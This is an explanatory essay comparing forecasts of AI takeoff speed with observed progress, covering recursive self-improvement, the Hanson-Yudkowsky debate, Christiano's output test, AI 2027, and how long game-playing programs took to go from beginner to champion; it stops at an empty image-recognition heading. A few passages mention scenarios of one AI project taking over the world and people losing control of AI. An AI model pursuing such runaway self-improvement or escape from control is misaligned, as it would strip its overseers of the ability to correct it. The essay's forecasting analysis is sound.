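# How fast AI capabilities have risen, compared with earlier predictions of takeoff speed

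## What is takeoff speed, and how fast was it expected to be?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. A society would have time to test systems, pass laws and change its mind if the transition took ten years, but not if it took ten days.

Takeoff is usually measured from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, to superintelligence, meaning AI that does nearly all of that work much better than the best people. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, calls this the classic definition in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) and credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cotra also finds both terms imprecise. Someone who applies the AGI label to a fairly mild system will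 date AGI earlier, and so will seem to expect a longer takeoff than someone with the same forecast of AI progress and a stricter definition.

### Time, effort and effects

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is the calendar time between two milestones, but the result depends heavily on which milestones are chosen. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson put about 10% on this taking less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten, and warned that the numbers were not robust. Davidson also measured the same predicted takeoff from 20% to 100% of AI research alone, and changing the milestones in this way moved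 the 10% estimate from less than three months to less than a year.

Another way to measure takeoff is by the amount of research effort or computing needed to get from human-level to superhuman AI. Forecasters often express this in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A tenfold gap in effective compute might take three years to close at one rate of investment and three months at another, so a small gap doesn't necessarily close quickly.

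Cotra prefers to judge takeoff speed by its effects on the world. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, and then produces in months, weeks or days technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same feedback loop has to include factories and chip plants as well as software, and the world becomes unrecognisable over some years. Cotra suspects that most people who are relaxed about AI expect no takeoff at all, only research that speeds up somewhat or merely avoids stagnation.

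### Benchmarks and curves

None of these yardsticks can be used before takeoff begins, so most of the evidence on AI progress comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions and the share that a system answers correctly. Researchers run successive systems on the same tasks and compare the scores. Eventually the best systems all score near the maximum, and the benchmark is said to be saturated. It can then no longer separate those systems or show how far their abilities exceed what it tests.

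Saturation also distorts the apparent speed of progress. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, regardless of how the underlying ability changes. If the questions are of similar difficulty, the period of rapid increase can be very short.

In an exponential trend, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and the time it takes to double is called its doubling time. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends each payment, the total paid rises in a straight line, to $10, $20 and $30 after one, two and three years. If the owner puts each payment into more bonds, the payments grow too. The first case is dy/dt = m, where the gain each year is constant. The second is dy/dt = m·y, where the gain is proportional to y, and its solution is exponential growth.

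The more dramatic takeoff predictions describe growth faster than exponential, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. A quantity that doubles every twelve months is 16 times larger after four years. If instead the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within two years. Physical limits would stop the growth somewhere, but nobody knows where.

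### When AI does the research

The argument for expecting doubling times to shrink goes back at least to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Later writers call the mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next.

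Good did not say how long the explosion would take, but in the passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. They did not, which suggests that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. The missed date is not evidence against the mechanism, because nobody had yet started it. A run of AI generations, each designed mainly by the one before, would support the mechanism if they arrived faster or improved more each time without extra human help. If AI designed AI better than any human team could, but progress continued at its old pace, that would count heavily against the mechanism.

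Bostrom gave the point where the loop closes a name, crossover. Beyond it, a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work and no longer from the work of people. Bostrom also wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After crossover, optimization power grows as the system gets smarter. Whether takeoff is fast then depends on whether recalcitrance grows faster, as it would if the easy improvements ran out.

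A reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, shows how far an ordinary tool is from crossover, the point where a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, a gain too small to notice. The writer was not persuaded by Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, and looked for evidence on how much extra effort speeds up a technology. Public spending on renewable energy research jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, yet measures of technical progress showed "surprisingly little relationship" to the funding. This one example shows that more effort does not always bring faster progress, though it comes from a field of slow physical equipment, and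 software may respond better.

Crossover could also happen gradually. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which early systems such as the coding model Codex speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human ones do the vast majority of the work. The last stages would then go by much faster than they would on a steady trend.

Progress before AI does most AI research and progress afterward are separate things to predict, even if the boundary between the two periods is blurred. Someone can expect decades of slow improvement by human researchers, followed by a month of extremely rapid progress. Steady progress on benchmarks today does not refute that prediction. It is better evidence about claims that cover the earlier period, such as the common reading of Eliezer Yudkowsky's scale of minds, which places the village idiot and Einstein very close together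 in intelligence.

### Weeks, or the whole economy

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff speed on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or hours one AI would become far smarter than anything else around and able to deliver decades' worth of technology in a short time.

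Yudkowsky argued that natural selection, a blind and roughly constant process, improved brains at a steady or mildly accelerating rate. Human brains, which also stayed roughly constant, then improved knowledge and technology at an exponential rate or faster. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would create a feedback loop, since each improvement could help it make the next. Yudkowsky held that such a loop should either fizzle out or blow up, because a gentle takeoff would require an oddly exact law of diminishing returns. As an example of fizzling, he pointed to a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, which can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. Another was EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then stalled.

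The simplest mathematical model allows a gradual takeoff under a wider range of conditions than the keyhole image suggests. Suppose ability y grows as dy/dt = c·y^k, where k measures how strongly present ability feeds into further gains. Ability reaches infinity in a finite time only if k is above 1. At k = 1 growth is exponential, and between 0 and 1 it speeds up while its percentage rate falls, which would look fairly gentle. Yudkowsky doubted that equations like these could describe a self-improving AI, and used evolutionary history to argue that returns do not fall off near the human level. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the later steps in human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. This is some evidence against a barrier just above human ability, but weak evidence about takeoff speed, because human evolution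 did not involve an intelligence improving its own design.

Hanson's main objection came from the history of tools. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team built the mouse, hypertext and networked computing, and used its own inventions to work on further ones. But the team did not take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools did not improve the team's brains.

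In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson used economic history to judge how fast an AI takeoff might be. He counted only three sudden and lasting jumps in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity in the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other new factors came and went without causing one. Hanson saw an AI's ability to redesign itself as one more new factor, so he thought it unlikely that a "small project machine in a basement" would take over the world in, say, a weekend.

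Hanson's view is often called gradual, though he expected economic growth to become very fast. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected that within about a century the economy would shift, over five years, to doubling every month or faster. An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he estimated that the transition would take roughly a decade. The two men disagreed partly about how long the transition would take, and at least as much about whether one project would race ahead of the world or the whole economy would speed up together.

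Yudkowsky's forecast would gain support if one project went from unremarkable to dominant within weeks of its AI taking over its own design. It would be seriously weakened if AI did most AI research for several years while rival companies stayed close to one another. However, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would still hold if FOOM took two years. A single team pulling away from everyone else would be evidence against Hanson's forecast.

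### What counts as slow

Bostrom's book classified takeoffs by duration. According to the research project AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff lasting a few weeks falls between the fast and moderate categories. Events can rule out individual categories. A year of human-level AI without superintelligence would rule out a fast takeoff, while superintelligence within five years of human-level AI would rule out a slow one. But someone has to decide when each milestone has passed, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria are generally ambiguous.

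In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids defining intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas growth of 4.3% a year doubles output in about 16 years. Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, but world output has not yet doubled in either four years or one.

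The word "slow" is confusing here. Christiano expected a gap of years between AI strong enough to produce 50% annual growth and AI strong enough to produce 100%. Bostrom would call that moderate, and most people would call it terrifyingly fast.

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of anything is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it will already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AGI exists, which makes this one of the few takeoff predictions that could be proved wrong before then. The limited historical evidence supports Christiano. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and,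 most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough.

Yudkowsky (2021) was willing to argue against Christiano's position, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a year in which output doubles. Christiano's argument was that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would come first. Yudkowsky replied that the first nuclear reactor was also preceded by a pile of uranium that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but only by one hour. This reply seems right as far as it goes, since the fact that a weaker version comes first doesn't determine how long before. Christiano also has to show that AI capability is less like a chain reaction and more like most technologies, where a slightly worse product is slightly less useful.

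World output is also an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI-driven part starts at a thousandth the size of the rest, it must double ten times to match it, and total output barely moves for most of that time. AI could therefore improve gradually for years but noticeably raise output only at the end, which would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. People could also lose control of AI before growth picks up at all.

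### A takeoff with dates

The best-known recent prediction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and has two alternative endings. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, takeoff lasts about a year, as AI systems take over OpenBrain's research and carry it on to superintelligence. That is at the short end of Bostrom's moderate class.

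The team later stressed that 2027 had been its single most likely year at publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. A late arrival would therefore be little evidence about the predicted speed. If AI takes over AI research in 2030 and superintelligence follows in 2031, the story's dates will be wrong but its takeoff speed roughly right. If AI takes over the research on schedule but superintelligence is still missing five years later, the predicted takeoff will have been too fast. Some of the story's details can be checked much sooner. For example, its model for late 2025, Agent-1, takes 4×10^27 arithmetic operations to train, about 200 times the story's figure for GPT-4. But a company could match that figure without making the length of the takeoff any less uncertain.

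## What does the scale from village idiot to Einstein claim?

Yudkowsky's scale of minds is a pair of diagrams that he used in lectures and published in his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. Each diagram is a horizontal line without units. The first has the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life, where people deal only with other humans. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, followed by the village idiot and Einstein side by side. All four are near the left end, and the line continues far beyond them.

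At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the longer line, saying Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, having reserved that end for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet.

### Room, effort and time

People have used the scale to support three claims: that there is a lot of room above human intelligence, that raising an AI from the bottom of the human range to the top takes little development effort, and that it takes little calendar time. Any of these can be true without the others. There could be a lot of room above Einstein even if AI needed forty years to get from the village idiot to him, and a small amount of work can take a long time if few people are doing it.

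The 2008 essay is mostly about how much room there is above human intelligence. Its examples of greater minds come from science fiction, which Yudkowsky admitted was not evidence. His better argument was that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, so it is remarkable that Einstein could do physics with one. Despite having trillions of synapses, a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) added a physical argument. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so it should be possible to run the same thoughts at least a million times faster. Yudkowsky did not think that speed alone would make a superintelligence, but this potential speedup does suggest that human brains are nowhere near the physical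 limits.

Yudkowsky still defends this claim. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that AI can run into bottlenecks, but they see no reason why the bottlenecks should lie close to human ability.

The essay only partly addresses development effort. Yudkowsky wrote that the two minds lie very close together "in the space of brain designs", which describes how much the two brains differ rather than how hard it is to get from one to the other.

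The essay gives no dates. The best-known version with dates is *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex by Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander wrote that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, for all anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Yudkowsky himself linked the scale to speed. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes his remark, cited in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence" because people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale. The jump would appear sharp even if the AI improved at a steady rate, with no self-improvement. The AI would seem stupid for years, because people lump together everything below the village idiot, and would then pass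 through the whole range they care about in a short time. Yudkowsky's forecasts of how long takeoff would last, which in 2013 ranged from seconds to years, rest instead on self-improvement, so a wide human range would not refute them. In 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein.

### The argument from shared brains

The case for a short distance begins with genetics. In a draft chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined an adaptation that needs ten genes, each present in half the population. If the genes are independent, the adaptation works in only (1/2)^10 of individuals, or 1 in 1,024. Natural selection cannot build complex adaptations this way, because a gene has to be common before other genes can come to depend on it. A sexually reproducing species therefore ends up sharing all its complex parts. Robins, for example, may differ in how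 smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

It follows that human brains share their complicated machinery and differ in minor adjustments. Yudkowsky compared the differences that intelligence tests measure to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". Separate species, however, can each evolve machinery that the other lacks. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thought better algorithms explained most of the gap in ability. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size were enough, our ancestors would have become human much sooner.

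The final step in the argument is that if the village idiot and Einstein have the same design, anyone who can build a mind like the village idiot's has already done nearly all the work needed to build one like Einstein's.

The genetic part of this seems sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. As evidence of shared design, Yudkowsky noted that the village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A reader of the original post on Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have all three as well, so two brains can have the same parts and still differ enormously in ability. The genetic argument avoids this problem because it covers fine machinery as well as large structures. But it shows only that the design differences between people are small, and a small change to a design can have a large effect and can take years to find.

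### Breaking a machine and improving it

AI Impacts makes a more fundamental objection in *The range of human intelligence*. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so every population carries some and individuals carry different numbers. How much people differ as a result depends on how often such mutations arise, how much damage a typical one does and how strongly selection acts against it. It does not depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so the variation in human intelligence is poor evidence of whether that is easy or almost impossible.

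Pulling a random wire out of a working radio will probably make it worse, but that doesn't mean that radios are easy to design or that adding a random wire would improve one. A repairer who has both the damaged radio and a working one will find them nearly identical and can fix the first by copying the second. An engineer whose best radio so far is no better than the damaged one has nothing to copy, and AI developers are in the engineer's position. AI Impacts also gives an extreme example. A brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a living person's, yet it would be strange to conclude that an AI at the brain-dead person's level needs only a little more work to reach the living person's.

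This objection weakens the argument from shared brains a good deal, which removes one reason to think the human range is easy to cross, but it doesn't show that crossing it is hard. Part of Yudkowsky's case also survives. Einstein discovered general relativity with a brain of roughly normal size, made of normal neurons, so developers who had built an ordinary human-like mind would know that a brilliant one was possible with similar materials, though not how long it would take to find.

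### Alexander's explanations

Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, but changed his mind after seeing AI Impacts' evidence that computers took decades to go from mediocre to world-class play in games such as chess. He looked for a reason and considered the mutation account, but thought it left too much unexplained, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than that between an average person and Einstein.

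Alexander suggested that the brain may be powerful hardware built for other purposes. It solves hard equations in milliseconds when someone catches a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He compared this to a child with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player might be using the brain in this roundabout way, while a master has found how to use more of its power. Chess ability would then vary widely among people even if their brains are nearly identical.

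Driving is a problem for this account. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them, so if the account is right, people should drive about equally well and AI should pass quickly from the level of the worst drivers to that of the best. Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck between those levels for some time.

Alexander also considered that AI might be far above people on some parts of a task and far below them on others, with an average that falls within the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had excellent reflexes and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. He was puzzled that the average landed in the human range so often. A reader, alexsloat, had a good answer, which was that people hold contests with computers only where both sides have a chance, and not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

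Language models have made the idea of uneven abilities more convincing. One commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* says these models are very hard to place on a line because they roughly match human experts at one task and are useless at another. The problem is older than language models. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) shows that a single line puts narrow AI below humans even though it beats them at its own task. If abilities are this uneven, AI has a different crossing time for each task.

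Alexander thought the explanation that best fitted the data was that the human range really is immense. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project gained points at a constant rate and took five years to reach the chimp, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, including more than 37 after passing the village idiot.

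Alexander invented these numbers, and the biological data he found do not settle whether they are realistic. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimp to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimp if you subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if you divide (a factor of three against a factor of five). Alexander also cited a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimp brains are 275 to 500. The spread among those men is not much smaller than the gap between the smallest human brain and the largest chimp brain. But brain size is a weak guide to intelligence among humans. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3, which means size accounts for roughly 9% of the variation.

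An immense human range would not necessarily make AI safer or its progress slower. If evolution took humans so far beyond other animals in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He acknowledged that chess engines and self-driving cars had not scaled up so easily.

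### How much people differ

AI Impacts collected evidence that people's performance varies widely on most tasks. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Programmers reportedly differ by a similar factor, though this is disputed. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Most of these people were already above average, since less able people rarely join such laboratories or competitions. But output depends on more than ability. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky argued that Einstein would have been just another genius if he had chosen a less important problem or given up sooner. A reader replied that choosing well and persisting may be part of what made Einstein smarter.

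Other measurements suggest a much narrower range. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler went through about ninety sets of data on human abilities and bodies, and in each compared the second person in every thousand with the 999th. William Stephenson's 1936 review of *The Range of Human Capacities* lists some of the ratios:

| Measure | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
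| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

In the LessWrong thread *Discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, the essayist Gwern takes such figures as a sign that humans are "stamped out from the same mold". The ratio could have been ten or a hundred, and there is no obvious reason it had to be two or three.

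Stephenson agreed that people differ less than is usually believed, but did not trust the ratios for mental abilities. On an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, the second and 999th people in a thousand would score 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. A test with more questions would increase the ratio. Wechsler's figure for IQ has a serious problem because an IQ of zero does not mean an absence of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The ratios for pulse and body weight do not have this problem, but we can learn little about minds from them.

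Wechsler's ratios and Shockley's can both be right. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of three separate abilities, and the best person is 2.3 times as good as the worst at each. The best person's output will then be about 12 times the worst's (2.3 × 2.3 × 2.3). Both sets of ratios matter for AI, because a narrow range in each underlying ability could still produce a wide range on the complicated tasks that people pay for.

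Training accounts for some of the spread too. The writer who opened the LessWrong discussion argued that the median practitioner of many skills is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world, and that the median person could not have invented general relativity. One commenter objected that this is circular, since such feats are famous because almost nobody can do them, and the writer accepted the point. Another commenter noted that the median person could not write a thousand years ago, and that schooling changed this without any change in people's brains.

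That commenter suggested comparing how quickly people and animals learn the same new task, and found a 1960s study in which subjects had to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn this, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys, and the best humans more than five times as fast as the children, although the differences in number of trials are similar (710 and 622). This is some evidence for a wide human range, but it comes from a single old study, and young children are a poor substitute for the least able adults.

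### The human range in computing power

For AI developers, the useful measure of the distance between two human levels is the resources needed to get from one to the other. In one part, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* suggests that genes affect people's intelligence partly through how much attention they give to abstractions, how long they spend learning in childhood and how motivated they are to follow a chain of thought. These correspond loosely to things that developers control, such as the amount of training and what it rewards. If so, developers could cross much of the human range with more resources and no new design.

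*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* (2026), a LessWrong post, estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to cross the human range. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. An AI's success rate on a typical benchmark rises by the same amount when effective compute increases about tenfold. The post therefore treats 50 IQ points as equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective compute. Almost everyone falls within 45 points of the average, and crossing that 90-point range would take about 60 times as much effective compute. The post describes this range as wider than expected. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, AI would cross it in a little under two years.

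The author guesses that the exchange rate is between 25 and 100 points per factor of ten, which would put the crossing time anywhere from eleven months to more than three and a half years. One commenter objected that people design benchmarks so that AI doesn't saturate them too quickly, in which case the rise from 10% to 90% partly reflects the designers' choices. The TrackingAI project, which gives models IQ questions kept offline, found a slower rise of 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026. At that rate, 90 points would take about five years, but the author considers the rate a lower bound because a model with uneven abilities keeps losing marks on its weakest kinds of question.

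## How long did AI take to pass from beginner to champion in games and image recognition?

Estimates of the human range in IQ points depend on an uncertain conversion between human and machine ability. But in games, people and programs can be compared directly by playing each other, and the records go back to the 1950s. AI Impacts used games to estimate how many years programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Its early results changed Alexander's mind about the scale from village idiot to Einstein, and fuller case studies followed, mostly in 2020.

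### Chess

Chess has unusually good records, thanks partly to the rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. Players gain points when they do better than their ratings predict and lose points when they do worse. For a player rated D points above an opponent, the prediction is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. With a lead of 400, the stronger player should score ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 Elo points multiplies that ratio by ten.

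AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at an Elo rating of about 800 and the top of the human range at 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The Elo formula predicts that a beginner would need about 160,000 games against Carlsen to score one point, although weak players do better in practice than it predicts. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, the first that could play a complete game, played at about 800, and the program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006. Chess programs therefore took about 49 years to cross the human range, gaining an average of 42 points a year.

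Both ends of this estimate are rough. The figure of 800 comes from a chart in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. Rybka's rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another. Elo ratings are strictly comparable only within one pool of players. Still, 2006 seems about right, because a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in a match that year.

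Chess programs gained an average of 42 points a year, but progress may have slowed after 1983, when a machine called Belle became the first to play at master level, with a rating of 2,250. Taken at face value, the ratings rose about 56 points a year up to Belle and 28 a year from Belle to Rybka. But the three ratings come from different sources, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found roughly linear progress on the Swedish list alone from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump on that list, in 2008, equaled only four years of ordinary progress and came when the association introduced a faster computer and a much stronger version of Rybka at the same time.

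When a program's Elo rating rises by the same amount each year, its ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent grows exponentially. A gain of 42 Elo points a year multiplies that ratio by about 1.28 every year. An opponent who starts far ahead will seem safe for a long time and then start losing within a few years, even though the program's rating is rising at a constant rate.

### Choosing the start and the finish

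Chess has several plausible answers, depending on the milestones. Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. If that match marks the top of the human range, AI took 40 years to go from beginner to champion. AI Impacts has used both 1997 and 2006 as the end date, and preferred 2006 in its study of how long AI takes to cross the human range, because winning one short match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Deep Blue's victory came 14 years after the computer Belle reached master level, and only nine years after a computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament, in 1988.

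AI took even longer to pass from beginner to champion in Go, more than 30 years by the estimate in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Grace dated the first Go program to 1968 and put programs above beginner level by 1987. The second date rests on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace set the end point at 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.

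Alexander recalled on Slate Star Codex that he had once given two much shorter timelines for the same progress. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a handicap of 11 stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one, so programs took about twenty years to go from needing a large handicap against a child to beating a champion. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, so the last stage took about six months. All three durations are correct, but only the longest covers the whole range of human skill.

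AlphaGo's six-month advance was large, but it followed a long period of improvement in Go programs and was not entirely unexpected. In January 2015, more than a year before Lee's defeat, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) described Go programs as not yet superhuman "but getting close".

The date when AI reached champion level is hardest to establish for English draughts, also called checkers. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the first program ran in 1951, and by 1956 the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel had one that could probably beat novices. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion. Nealey did not win that title until four years later, so the game is weaker evidence of the program's skill than IBM's publicity suggested.

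The checkers program Chinook became world champion in 1994, when Marion Tinsley, who had pancreatic cancer, withdrew from their match after six draws. Chinook never won a match against Tinsley, who was well ahead of every other human player. If the top of the human range is the best player ever, a program came close to it in 1994, some 38 years after Samuel's demonstration. A program may have reached the level of an ordinary leading professional sooner.

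In the video game StarCraft, the endpoint is even further below champion level. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that a program without access to hidden information could have beaten a new player as early as the game's release in 1998. This start date rests on private conversations with people who write such programs. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won five games to none against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, a strong professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The interval is 20 years, but AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, so the start and end dates are for slightly different games.

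Observers complained that AlphaStar won through faster and more accurate control than any human could manage. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought this mostly correct. The program would have reached champion level later if it had been limited to human speed. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on the European servers in 2019, still below the very best. AI therefore took more than 20 years to go from beginner to champion in StarCraft.

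### What computing power and money bought

Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the depth of the search. If each side has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. A steady gain in depth therefore requires exponential growth in computing power.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with playing strength in chess and Go programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. That growth alone corresponds to a gain of 34 points a year, and the actual average was 37.6.

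Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. These correlations don't establish how much of the progress came from hardware, because two things that both rise for sixty years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. When Thompson and colleagues compared changes from one program to the next, the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power fell to 93 points in chess, with weak statistical support. It held up much better in Go, at 209 points. To argue that computing power caused the gains, the team relied mainly on other evidence, including engineers' experiments and how much developers paid for bigger machines.

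Software mattered as well. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on a 1994 home computer would have matched Kasparov. With better algorithms, a home computer could have reached champion level three years before Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

Spending also affected when AI reached each level. The cost of the hardware in leading chess systems peaked around the Kasparov matches of 1996 and 1997 and then fell. In Go it peaked in 2008, when one team borrowed supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo in 2016. AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. A field that attracts a rich company late tends to progress slowly and then reach champion level suddenly, as Go did, because the company brings resources that earlier researchers lacked.

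### Image recognition

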